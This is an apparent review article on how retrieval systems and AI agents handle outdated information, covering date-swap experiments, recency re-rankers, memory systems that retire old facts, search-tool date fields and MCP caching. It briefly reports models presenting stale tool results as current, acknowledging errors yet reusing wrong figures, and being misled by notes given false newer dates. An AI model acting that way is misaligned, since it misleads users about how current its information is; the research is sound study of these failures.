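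Swapping the collection dates alone cut accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models, across 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Most of the new errors came from the older version of the page, whose collection date now matched the date in the question. On a smaller set of pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection time.

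The swap barely affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lowering their scores on 128 pages by at most 2.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the pages, they could answer only about a fifth and a twelfth of the questions, respectively, so they weren't relying on memory. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which both models do. When Oh and colleagues let an open model, Qwen3.5, reason first, its loss shrank from 30 points to 11. But reasoning isn't enough, since another open model that reasons, Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 52 points.

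This result is encouraging for current models, but Oh and colleagues always supplied the newer version, along with the correct revision times. GPT-5.5, by contrast, had received only one outdated document. A model may choose well between two dated versions and still accept an old one when the search has missed the new one.

The experiment suggests that developers who use other models risk lowering accuracy if they add dates to a prompt without considering what the dates mean. Oh and colleagues also tried showing the true collection date, which was the same for both versions and months after the date in question. Three of the five open models were less accurate with the collection date than without it. Part of the drop came from adding the field at all, so the date itself may not have been the problem. But if a prompt has room for only one date, the revision time is more useful.

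Such results also depend heavily on the questions asked. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reran two earlier tests that gave conflicting results on whether documents correct a model more easily on facts that change over time or on facts that don't. Each result held under its original conditions, but neither held with the other test's questions and with models of different sizes.

### Scoring passages by age

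The model has to make fewer of these choices when the search puts the current document first. Grofsky's formula, given in the first section, scores a passage as 0.7 times its similarity to the question, plus a recency term that starts at 0.3 and halves every 14 days. The table applies the formula to two questions about the reservoir, using invented similarities.

| Question | Passage | Similarity | Age | Score |
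|---|---|---|---|---|
| How full is the reservoir? | Bulletin giving 41% | 0.80 | 1 day | 0.560 + 0.286 = 0.846 |
| How full is the reservoir? | Bulletin giving 55% | 0.82 | 28 days | 0.574 + 0.075 = 0.649 |
| How much water can it hold? | Bulletin giving 41% | 0.60 | 1 day | 0.420 + 0.286 = 0.706 |
| How much water can it hold? | Engineers' report with the capacity | 0.85 | 10 years | 0.595 + 0.000 = 0.595 |

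For the first question, the formula correctly ranks yesterday's bulletin above last month's, even though the older one is slightly more similar to the question. For the second, it wrongly ranks the bulletin above the report because the bulletin is new. Only the report gives the reservoir's capacity, which hasn't changed.

The size of this bias follows from the weights. A very old passage ranks above one from today only if

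0.7 × (similarity of old − similarity of new) > 0.3

The old document's similarity score must therefore be more than 0.43 higher than the new page's, on a scale where unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1. Few correct old documents will score that much higher than a new page on the same subject.

The formula scored perfectly on security logs, but that test could not reveal this drawback because every freshness question was about the latest event. The score stayed perfect when Grofsky lowered the weight on similarity to 0.4, but it fell to two-thirds at a weight of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for recency. Grofsky recommends a shorter half-life for news and a longer one for technical documentation. That helps if a collection contains one kind of material, but the same website may well list both a reservoir's level, which changes often, and its capacity, which rarely does.

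### A re-ranker that looks for replacements

Ahmed and colleagues tried a somewhat richer rule. From the four passages most similar to the question, their re-ranker chooses the one with the highest score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces or withdraws something

Recency is 1 for the newest year in the collection and 0 for the oldest. The last term is a small bonus for wording that marks a change, which comes closer than a date does to showing that older information has been replaced. The researchers then gave the chosen documents to two models and measured the poisoning rate.

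| Field and model | Search by similarity | With re-ranker, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains ranged from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four were statistically significant. They are useful but modest, since outdated documents still spoiled more than half of the answers. One probable reason is that the re-ranker can't promote a current document that the first search left out of its four candidates.

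When the documents had no dates, the rates changed by between 1 point for the worse and 4 points for the better, and none of the changes was significant. When the researchers supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any field, which was worse than ignoring dates.

This rule also penalizes old documents more than Grofsky's does. It weights recency and similarity equally, so a passage from the oldest year would need a similarity score more than 1.0 higher to outrank one from the newest, which is impossible in practice. The test could not reveal this problem because each question came with one current document and two outdated ones, so newer was always better.

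Developers can also ask a language model to do the re-ranking, but that doesn't guarantee a more balanced treatment of dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests this with 100 passages ranked by relevance and given false publication dates, from January 1926 for the most relevant to January 2025 for the least relevant. A model that ranked only by recency would reverse the list. Oh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such dates affect the ranking.

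*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model writes its answer and leaves the search alone. The method has the model judge whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, then gives more influence to documents that do and that lead to a confident next word. It had the best result in 28 of 30 comparisons. But an outdated document can also be complete and confident, and the researchers deliberately wrote theirs that way, in the present tense and without any "archived" label. The method doesn't use the documents' date fields, so it must rely on periods mentioned in the question or the text. Yadav's approach avoids the conflict by retiring superseded facts before the search, though so far only in agents' memories.

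### Old rules that still apply

The capacity of a reservoir is an easy case, because there is only one answer. Regulations are harder, since an old rule can remain in force for some people after a new one has replaced it for everyone else. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a university that changed its graduation requirements in 2021 but let students who had enrolled earlier keep the old ones. If a student who enrolled in 2020 asks whether they need a thesis, the older document has the right answer. A recency rule, or a model that had learned always to prefer the latest version, would choose the new one.

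The method ranks documents by how well each one's validity interval fits the period in the question. In simplified form, the distance is zero if that period falls inside the interval, and otherwise it is the time to the nearest end of the interval. For example, if the old rules cover students who enrolled from 2015 to 2020 and the new rules cover those who enrolled from 2021 onwards, a question about a student who enrolled in 2020 has a distance of zero to the old rules and one year to the new ones. The full formula also uses the dates when the question and the documents entered the system, and it gives time less weight when the question contains no clear period.

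Nam and colleagues tested this on questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right documents appear near the top of the first five results.

| Method, using a search that matches words | Score |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.21 |
| Discard documents whose period doesn't fit | 0.17 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.28 |
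| Filter using the correct dates from the answer key | 0.33 |

Discarding documents by date did worse than ignoring dates. A likely explanation is that when a date is extracted incorrectly, a strict filter can remove the right document, while a ranking method only moves it down. With the correct dates, filtering was the best method, so the weakness was in extracting the dates, not in using validity intervals. Even then the score was low, so much of the difficulty had nothing to do with time. All 12,000 questions were in Korean. A language model wrote both the questions and the documents, and real regulations may state their dates less clearly.

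All of these methods also need to know which period the question is about. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on such questions, calls retrieval an open problem when the intended time is only implied. Chen, Chen and Chen (2026), in *DeFuzzRAG*, address part of this problem by using a small model to turn vague expressions such as "a few years later" into dates, then filtering documents by date. This raised the share of searches that found the right document by 15.7% on questions that the researchers had deliberately made vague. The filter still depends on the documents being dated correctly.

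If a collection keeps every version of a page, the system can pick the latest version from on or before the date in the question. Oh and colleagues found that this improved accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points on questions about the earlier of two dates, compared with showing the model both versions. However, the system may pick a version with an error that was corrected later. If a page gave the wrong winner of a 2020 election until an editor fixed it in 2022, the system would use the uncorrected version for a question about 2020.

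## Agents that reuse old tool results and memories

Outdated material can also come from an AI agent's own earlier work. Suppose that at 09:10 a user asks an agent about a flight. The agent calls a tool, the airline's booking system, and replies that four seats are left at $212. At 15:40 the user returns and asks, "Is there room for two colleagues as well?" The earlier result is still in the conversation, so the agent can use it to answer "Yes, four seats are left" without calling the tool again, even though the result is six and a half hours old.

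The model may miss the time gap because it "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). Das (2026), in *TIME*, points out that unless the text gives the time, models usually respond to a user returning after two weeks as if only seconds had passed.

### When people would check again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents check again when people would want them to. Its test, TicToc, has 76 scenarios, grouped by how quickly the information changes. The table gives the average time before the user's last question.

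| Time sensitivity | Scenarios | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | Airline baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | 25 | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | 22 | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

GPT-4o wrote conversations based on examples the researchers wrote. After another model and the researchers removed the flawed ones, 1,864 remained. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result and comes in three versions that differ only in the final time gap.

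For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool. Of the 5,592 versions, the researchers kept the 3,016 with a clear preference. The test therefore leaves out almost half the cases, in which people were unsure or disagreed. It measures agreement with people's preferences, because the conversations are invented and there is no real seat or price to check.

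The two groups of cases differ in size, so Cheng and colleagues use a balanced score:

score = ½ × (share of "check" cases in which the agent called a tool + share of "don't check" cases in which it answered directly)

An agent that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. An agent that calls a tool in 70% of the "check" cases and 40% of the others scores ½ × (70% + 60%) = 65%.

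None of the 18 models scored above 65%. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55%, as expected, since the three versions of each conversation then looked identical. Timestamps on every message helped OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen models. But most models responded by calling tools more often in both groups of cases, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling the cases apart. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four percentage points, which suggests that subtracting one time from another was not the main difficulty.

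The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of turns as a rough sign of how old their information is. If so, a short conversation with a gap of several hours, like the one about the flight, is especially likely to mislead them.

### Reminders and further training

Telling the models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to check again helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering did not help much either, and they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces.

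Further training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favor a preferred response over a rejected one. They adjusted the models more strongly on cases where the human judges agreed more. They trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 50 scenarios, and the models improved greatly on the other 26. Since the test scenarios were new, the models had learned more than a list of which tools to call again.

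However, TicToc scores only whether a model calls a tool. If a model checked a flight at 09:10 and reuses the result at 15:40, "four seats were left at 09:10" and "four seats are left" count as the same response, although only the first is honest. A model could therefore do well on the test without learning to tell users how old a reused result is.

### Why one expiry time does not work

An agent can rely on a result that is too old, or it can repeat a check that it doesn't need. The balanced score counts both errors equally, but their consequences vary. Looking up a baggage policy twice wastes a few seconds, while quoting an old auction price could lose the auction. A needless call can also do harm if the tool changes something. In some TicToc conversations, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, and an agent that obeys might make a second booking.

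A fixed expiry time for all tool results, much like the maximum-age check on prices, works poorly because some information changes faster than the rest. With a one-hour limit, an agent would reuse a 50-minute-old auction price that may be out of date, but would look up a baggage policy again after an hour when it probably hasn't changed. Shortening the limit causes more needless checks, and lengthening it causes more stale answers.

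*ToolCaching* (2026) instead describes a system in which a language model estimates a lifetime for each request, and fixed rules then determine whether to store the result. The system never stores the results of commands, or any result with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less. Separate lifetimes suit auctions and baggage policies better than a single limit, but each is still a guess about when something will change. The last seat can sell ten seconds after the agent checks. The agent can also make its own result out of date by booking one of the four seats.

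Whether the agent should check again also depends on what the user asks. If the user asks at 15:40 what the fare was that morning, the 09:10 result is the right source, because a new check would return the afternoon fare.

An expiry time at least limits the age of the data. *ChurnBench* (2026) uses a simulated company to show that the refresh interval determines the age of data refreshed on a schedule. A record with a one-day lifetime was about one day old at the time of the test, whether the system had first built its store one day or 28 days earlier. An agent that knew only when the store was created could therefore greatly overstate the record's age.

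Checking again doesn't guarantee a new result, because the tool may return a stored copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services by having them repeatedly request web pages with various caching instructions, at intervals from 2.5 to 80 minutes. All three services in the results reused pages marked "no-cache", an instruction to confirm with the website before every reuse. If an agent fetches a page at 15:40 through such a service, it can't safely write "as of 15:40" unless the service also reports when it made the copy.

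### Agents that read the clock and ignore it

The models tested in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November 2026 on appointments that had passed. In one example, an assistant has noted that the user has a medical check-up on May 6 and should fast beforehand. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes don't record whether the user went to the check-up.

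The question gives no date, but the agent can call a clock. The table covers questions asked 30 or 120 days after the appointment. Its last two columns cover answers given after a clock call, leaving out any the automatic judge could not classify.

| Model | Called the clock | Treated the appointment as still ahead | Gave acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
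| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 3 of 23 |

A fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the appointment and nearly always treated it as still ahead.

The models usually recognized that the date had passed, but across three versions of the test, 120 of 346 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of those 120, the model's reasoning included the fact that the date was over. Llama-8B similarly labelled medical advice as superseded and then followed it. The difference between the two DeepSeek models suggests that developers can fix the problem, although the study does not show what changed between them.

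How the agent received the date made a large difference. When the researchers put the current date in the user's message, the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 71 to 28 out of 118. When they added a note stating both dates and that the appointment had passed, the number fell from 73 to none out of 123. Developers can compare the dates with a few lines of code, so they have little reason to leave this to the model.

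But the note caused some answers to assume that the user had attended the check-up. About 54% of the answers used words associated with completion. That count includes cautious wording such as "if you have finished", so the real share of unjustified assumptions is lower. An honest agent would say that the check-up was due on May 6 and ask whether it took place.

A longer absence didn't make models less likely to treat the appointment as upcoming. When Su and colleagues inserted a completed clock call, 18 of 93 answers made this mistake after a 30-day absence and 30 of 93 after a 120-day absence. One likely reason is that the notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day. They suggest that models apply such words to the day of the new question. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and the plan in the notes probably made the test harder than many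 real cases.

### How a new fact retires an old one

Many agents also save facts for use in later conversations. Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, prevents old and new values from competing by retiring the old one when the new one arrives. For the service that moved from port 8000 to port 8080, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the new sentence into a subject ("the port the service runs on"), a relation ("is") and an object ("8080").
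2. The system looks for an active entry with the same subject and relation, and finds one with the object "8000".
3. Because the objects differ, it closes the old entry, records an end time and links it to the new entry. If they were the same, it would treat the new sentence as a duplicate.
4. When the agent later asks about the port, the system searches by similarity but leaves out retired entries. It gives the agent the original sentence, which preserves more detail than the three-part version.

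Step 3 uses a fixed rule rather than the similarity scores that failed to separate contradictions from repetitions. The old entry stays in the database, but ordinary searches don't return it.

Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary RAG on four sets of 20 or 30 changed facts about software. The table shows the results when the model had to answer. An answer that mentioned both values could count as both right and outdated.

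| What changed | RAG, right | RAG, outdated | MemStrata, right | MemStrata, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and settings in code | 63% | 40% | 93% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 65% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Software versions | 85% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 65% | 35% | 95% | 0% |

RAG did best on software versions, probably because the model treated the higher number as newer. When the model could decline to answer, RAG's accuracy fell to between 20% and 43%, but it gave fewer outdated answers. Adding a language model as a re-ranker barely changed the results but raised the search time from about 2 seconds to 18.

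On two sets of facts that had not changed, MemStrata scored 82% and 30%, compared with 86% and 30% for RAG. When Yadav turned off the retirement rule, average accuracy on the changed facts fell from 99% to 33%, so the rule accounts for most of the gain.

An earlier version of the test marked old statements with the label "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label cut accuracy by 14 percentage points for RAG with a re-ranker and by 4 for MemStrata. The label had inflated the scores of systems that could not identify old statements themselves, so researchers should leave such labels out of their tests. Developers, however, have reason to add them, since models can evidently use correct labels.

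Showing an agent reliable dates can work about as well as withholding older versions of a fact, and it also lets the agent tell the user how the fact has changed. Murshed compared two memories that always returned the same current fact first, but one of them also returned older versions. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 33% of questions correctly with the older versions present and 98% without them. When each statement included its year, accuracy was 98% with both memories. Yadav's claim that RAG can't avoid outdated answers "by construction" is too strong, because the RAG system in Yadav's test did not show the model any dates.

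### Where the retirement rule fails

The rule works only if the system recognizes that two sentences are about the same thing. Yadav's main tests made this easy by changing only one value in an otherwise identical sentence. In a test with freer prose, the system extracted the facts reliably in only about 44% of cases, and MemStrata scored 62%, while RAG with a re-ranker scored 74%. Murshed found that a memory system that matched facts by a person's full name returned the current fact first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

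A system may correctly mark a fact as outdated but still return it in searches. In Murshed's test of 150 facts, Graphiti, a memory product, marked most superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. The search returned a current fact first 35% of the time. This rose to 83% when Murshed put the valid facts first.

MemStrata also treats the order in which it receives statements as the order in which they became true. If an agent has stored the correct port, 8080, and then reads an old manual that gives 8000, MemStrata could mark 8080 as outdated. Google made a similar mistake when it indexed the 2002 article about United Airlines under the date of the crawl.

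Models can make the same mistake without such a rule. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a calendar entry with the correct meeting room and an old note with the wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed the plain note. But at the strongest setting, which made the note look newer and added other misleading cues, it followed the note every time, while the smallest model did so 63% of the time. In a separate test, dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry caused a jump in errors. The larger models could read the dates correctly, which made them easier to mislead with a false one.

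A fact can also stop being useful without anything contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. MemStrata's rule would keep both statements active because they have different subjects. An agent planning the next commute might then suggest the bicycle.

Across 400 such cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When a later statement changed the same aspect of the user's life, such as the city they lived in, Gemini recognized the old belief as outdated in 92% of cases when asked directly. It corrected the belief in only 30% of cases when the question assumed it was still true. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

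Chao and colleagues also built a memory system, CUPMEM, which marks entries as active or stale and has a third marker for when the old value is no longer safe to use but the new one is unknown. After the broken leg, for example, the agent might have no reliable information about how the user gets to work. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%. But on ordinary requests that required using the new information without a hint, it scored only 32% and 43% on the two kinds of conflict, below Gemini's 71% and 55%. The third marker is still a good idea, because a system with only "active" and "stale" can't record that the current value is unknown.

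### What the agent can tell the user about age

An agent that correctly decides when to check its data still needs a time it can report. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to choose actions such as reusing or refreshing stored data, and gave it the elapsed time as a number outside the text. It chose correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 55% without the time. A model trained with the time written in the prompt did better, at 99%. The model given the number outside the text did poorly, at 51%, on a kind of rule it had practised only in combination with others.

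Text from a user or a web page can't alter a hidden number. But if the number is wrong, the model usually acts on it anyway, and the user can't tell. The test also did not require the model to report the elapsed time, so it gives no evidence that a model could turn the hidden number into a sentence such as "I checked six hours ago".

The table shows what each kind of record would support, using the flight and the port.

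| What the agent has | What it could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| An earlier result without a time | "An earlier check found four seats. I don't know when that was." |
| An earlier result with its time | "Four seats were left at 09:10, six and a half hours ago." |
| A new result directly from the airline | "Three seats were left at 15:40." |
| A stored result with a one-hour limit | "Three seats were left when I last checked, within the past hour." |
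| A memory that retires old facts | "The latest note, from March 3, gives port 8080. It replaced a note that gave 8000." |
| A fact marked "unknown" | "You used to cycle to work, but that may have changed." |

The sentence about the port gives the date of the note because MemStrata's tests did not use the dates on which the facts changed. The service could have moved to port 8080 weeks before anyone told the agent. "Active" means only that nothing recorded later contradicts the memory. If the service moved again in June and nobody told the agent, port 8080 would still be active in December, and the agent would need to query the service to find out that it had moved.

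## What data suppliers pass on and how a model should word its answer

An agent can report the age of a search result only if it receives a date. According to AI companies' developer documentation, many of their search tools don't return one.

### Date fields in search tools

Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a field called "page_age", defined as "When the site was last updated". The field holds a date, not an age. In one sample result, the Wikipedia article on the mathematician Claude Shannon has the value "April 30, 2025". Another sample result lacks the field, and Anthropic doesn't explain what that means. An update date is weak evidence about any single fact, because someone can correct a spelling and change the date without checking the rest of the article.

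The date can also disappear before the reader sees the answer. Claude's citations contain the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text, but no date. To show the date, a developer has to find the cited page in the search results and copy it from there. In newer versions of the search tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before it reads them, so it sees the date only if the code keeps it. Developers can also leave these filtered results out of the response, which removes the date too.

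OpenAI's *Web search* gives each citation's address, title and position in the text. Developers can also request a list of every address the model consulted, but the documentation shows no date for any of them. They can restrict the tool to stored pages, but the documentation shows no field for when OpenAI stored them. OpenAI's sample question for this mode is when the Eiffel Tower opened, which an old copy can answer, though it would not be good enough for the reservoir's level.

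For web pages, Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* lists an address, a title and a domain. In Google's sample answer about the Euro 2024 football tournament, one source is titled "aljazeera.com" and has an address on a Google server, so the reader sees neither the headline nor the article's own address, which often contains a date. Developers receive these fields, but Gemini itself may still find a date in the text of a page.

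Perplexity supplies the most date information. Its search results include both a publication date and a "last_updated" field, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity unveils Search API for startups, enterprises, and agent builders*. With both dates, a system can tell that somebody changed a 2016 article in 2023. TanStack's *Perplexity Search* documents software that connects other programs to Perplexity. That software treats both dates as optional and drops a field called "server_time", which is presumably when Perplexity answered the request.

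| Search tool | Date with each result | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "page_age", missing from one sample | Last update |
| GPT models | None documented | |
| Gemini | None documented | |
| Perplexity | "date" and "last_updated", both optional | Publication and last update |

None of the four tools has a field for the observation time. For the reservoir bulletin, they could at best supply Monday's publication date. The time of the reading, 06:00, appears only in the bulletin's text, so the model has to find it there and include it in the answer.

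OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links. Anthropic also requires citations when developers show its output directly to users. Neither company's page on these rules requires a date beside the link, whereas stock exchanges make vendors show a notice with delayed prices.

### What the Model Context Protocol says about age

Many agents get data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A server supplies data when a client within the AI application requests it. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lets a server add a "lastModified" time to a file or other resource, but doesn't require it.

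Model Context Protocol documentation defines the field as the time the resource was last modified, but its examples include the time someone attached the resource. If a user attaches a 2019 report to a chat in December 2026, the field could contain either date. A model that treated the attachment date as the report's date would repeat Google's mistake with the United Airlines article.

In July 2026 a revision of the standard added another field, "ttlMs", which gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat a response as fresh (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). McCaffrey proposed the field in *TTL for List Results* (2026), partly because clients could not tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. Chainlink's heartbeat provides similar information for prices.

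Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives the rule:

a response is fresh while current time < time received + ttlMs

The clock starts when the client receives the response, so a day-old reading can count as fresh, as it can in a web cache.

Intermediate copies can make old data look fresh. MCP allows a shared gateway, a computer that passes responses to many clients, to store public responses. If the gateway stores a reading with a one-hour lifetime and forwards it 55 minutes later with the lifetime unchanged, the client starts a new hour. The client could then treat the reading as fresh until it is almost two hours old. The web's caching standard avoids this by counting the time a response has spent in other caches. MCP's caching rules have no equivalent, so the gateway would have to shorten the lifetime before forwarding the response.

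If a server leaves out the lifetime, the client should treat the response as stale immediately. Clients may keep using a stale response when they can't reach the server. That can be better than having no data, but the rules don't require the client to tell the model or the user that the response is stale. An assistant that has used a stale response in this way should say that it could not refresh the data.

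Servers can also notify clients when a resource changes, though this feature is optional. A notification ends the stored copy's lifetime early, so a subscribed client doesn't have to check for updates.

A server must state a lifetime when it returns a resource or a list of what it offers, but not when it returns the result of a tool call. An airline's booking system would normally be a tool, so the agent that found four seats at 09:10 might receive no lifetime with its result. The tool's developer can solve this by including the time in the result.

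Repeating a request may not return newer information until the stored response's lifetime ends. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the standard's Python client stores responses by default and reuses them for identical requests until then.

### What developers ask of their models

Whether a model searches also depends partly on its instructions. Anthropic describes Claude as searching for current prices, scores and news, and for facts about people or organizations that may have changed, but answering directly when asked about settled facts or content already in the conversation. Both descriptions apply when the user returns at 15:40 to ask about the flight, because the number of seats changes but an earlier number is in the conversation. A developer can settle such conflicts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

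Developers' general rules on honesty also apply to old information. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, the model should express no more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implications. Claude would break this second rule if it took the previous day's reading and said "The reservoir is 41% full" without giving the date.

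The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), which sets out how its models should behave, ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking rightly discourages needless hedging, but a model can date its information without hedging. "The level was 41% at 06:00 on Monday" is a confident statement that will still be right after the level changes, whereas "The level is 41%" may already be wrong.

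In 2025, Anthropic's published instructions told its Claude 4 models neither to agree with nor to contradict claims about events after their knowledge cutoff. An assistant following that rule would not have denied Maduro's capture, but it would have left the user without an answer. The rule is therefore best as a fallback for when the assistant can't search.

### Market prices as a test

Some assistants receive data directly from partners rather than from web pages. OpenAI's search tool can use outside feeds for sport, weather and finance, and the financial feed appears among the sources as "oai-finance". OpenAI describes these feeds as "real-time" on a page that doesn't list the suppliers or any delay. The model still needs the time of the last trade, as it does with the exchanges' own "real-time" data.

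If a feed is delayed, the notice saying so has to reach the user too. A notice on a price chart does little good if the model repeats the price below it without the notice, and a voice assistant has no chart. The UTP Plan's rules already cover telephone services that read prices aloud, which is a clear precedent for speaking the notice. Software could add the notice by a fixed rule, as Tay recommends for retractions, instead of relying on the model to include it.

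A calculated figure may not show how old its inputs are. One of Anthropic's sample requests is for Claude to find the current prices of Apple and Alphabet shares and work out which company has the better price-to-earnings ratio. That ratio is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, so it depends on when the price was recorded and which period the earnings cover.

Suppose a company earned €4 per share in 2025, and its shares cost €50 in 2024 and €80 now. The price-to-earnings ratio is now 80 ÷ 4 = 20. If an assistant uses the 2024 price, it gets 12.5, which makes the shares look much cheaper than they are, and neither number shows the mistake.

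Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, report an error of this kind, where an assistant combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. Both work for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, though the paper doesn't necessarily reflect its views. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026.

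They tried three approaches. The first was a simple request, and the second was a request for the most recent data on specified financial measures. In the third, a person reviewed the answers and had the assistant correct errors, including outdated figures.

Outdated figures kept appearing, sometimes because an assistant mixed old content with newly retrieved content or reused numbers from an earlier query. Assistants also acknowledged errors and then went on using the wrong values. They improved over the ten months but still had these problems in January 2026. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to report error rates because these depend heavily on the prompt and the model, so the paper can't show how common outdated figures were.

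It reports that portfolios based on the assistants' scores beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month with the simple request, 2.24% with the detailed one and 3.04% with human review. The 0.35% is too small to distinguish from chance. The gain from human review can't be attributed to newer data alone, because the reviewers also corrected arithmetic errors and misunderstandings of financial terms.

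Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend requiring a source for every number, with details such as the publication date, and then checking that source. This is good advice, but a page published today can still contain last year's share price. For the company above, a better answer would be "20, based on Friday's closing price and earnings for 2025".

### Six ways to word an answer

The table shows several ways a model can handle old information. In each example, it is 08:00 on Tuesday, December 1, and the reservoir's latest published reading is 26 hours old.

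| Choice | Possible answer | Case for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a date | "41% at 06:00 on Monday, November 30" | The reader never has to guess | It clutters answers about things that don't change |
| Give a date only when it matters | The level with a date, the capacity without one | Answers are shorter and the dates stand out | The model has to judge which facts change |
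| State the age | "41%, measured 26 hours ago" | The reader doesn't have to subtract | It becomes wrong if someone reads it later |
| State how long it holds | "41% on Monday; the next figure is due at 11:00 today" | The reader learns when to look again | Many facts have no known end |
| Check again | "I've checked, and Monday's 41% is still the latest published figure" | It can replace an old value with a new one | It takes time and may return a stored copy |
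| Decline | "I can't tell you this morning's level" | It avoids a dangerous guess | It withholds a figure that could still be useful |

By default, a model should give a date for anything that could have changed since it was observed, and leave the date out otherwise. A reader who asks how much water the reservoir can hold, for example, doesn't need a timestamp. If it's unclear whether a fact could have changed, the model should include the date, because an unnecessary date does less harm than letting the reader believe old information is current.

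Adding the information's age to its date and time is useful when the reader has to act soon, as the radar-label experiment suggests. If the source supplies an end date or the time of the next update, that is worth including too. This helps other AI systems that read the answer later, since large models handled outdated documents far better once the prompt stated when those documents stopped applying.

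If the tool can return a new value, checking again is better than careful wording. An assistant should decline only as a last resort, and it needs to decline only the claim about the present. It can decline to give this morning's water level and still report Monday's reading, so that the engineer at the sluice gate knows to look for a newer one and the journalist has a usable figure.

### The cost of constant warnings

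Developers can easily put "this may be out of date" under every answer, but people learn to ignore warnings that rarely matter. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research on the alerts that software shows when doctors prescribe drugs, and found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those dismissals were probably justified because the alert didn't apply to the patient, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

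Warning about only some answers can also make people trust the others too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. People were more likely to believe the unmarked false headlines than if there had been no warnings, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared.

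If the same happens with dates, readers of an assistant that usually dates old information will take an undated answer to be current. This is harmless for the year a bridge opened, but dangerous if the date is missing because the search tool didn't supply one. The assistant should therefore use different wording for "I checked this today" and "I don't know how old this is", instead of leaving both undated. The prediction about how readers will take undated answers is reasonable but untested, because the headline experiments concerned truth rather than age.

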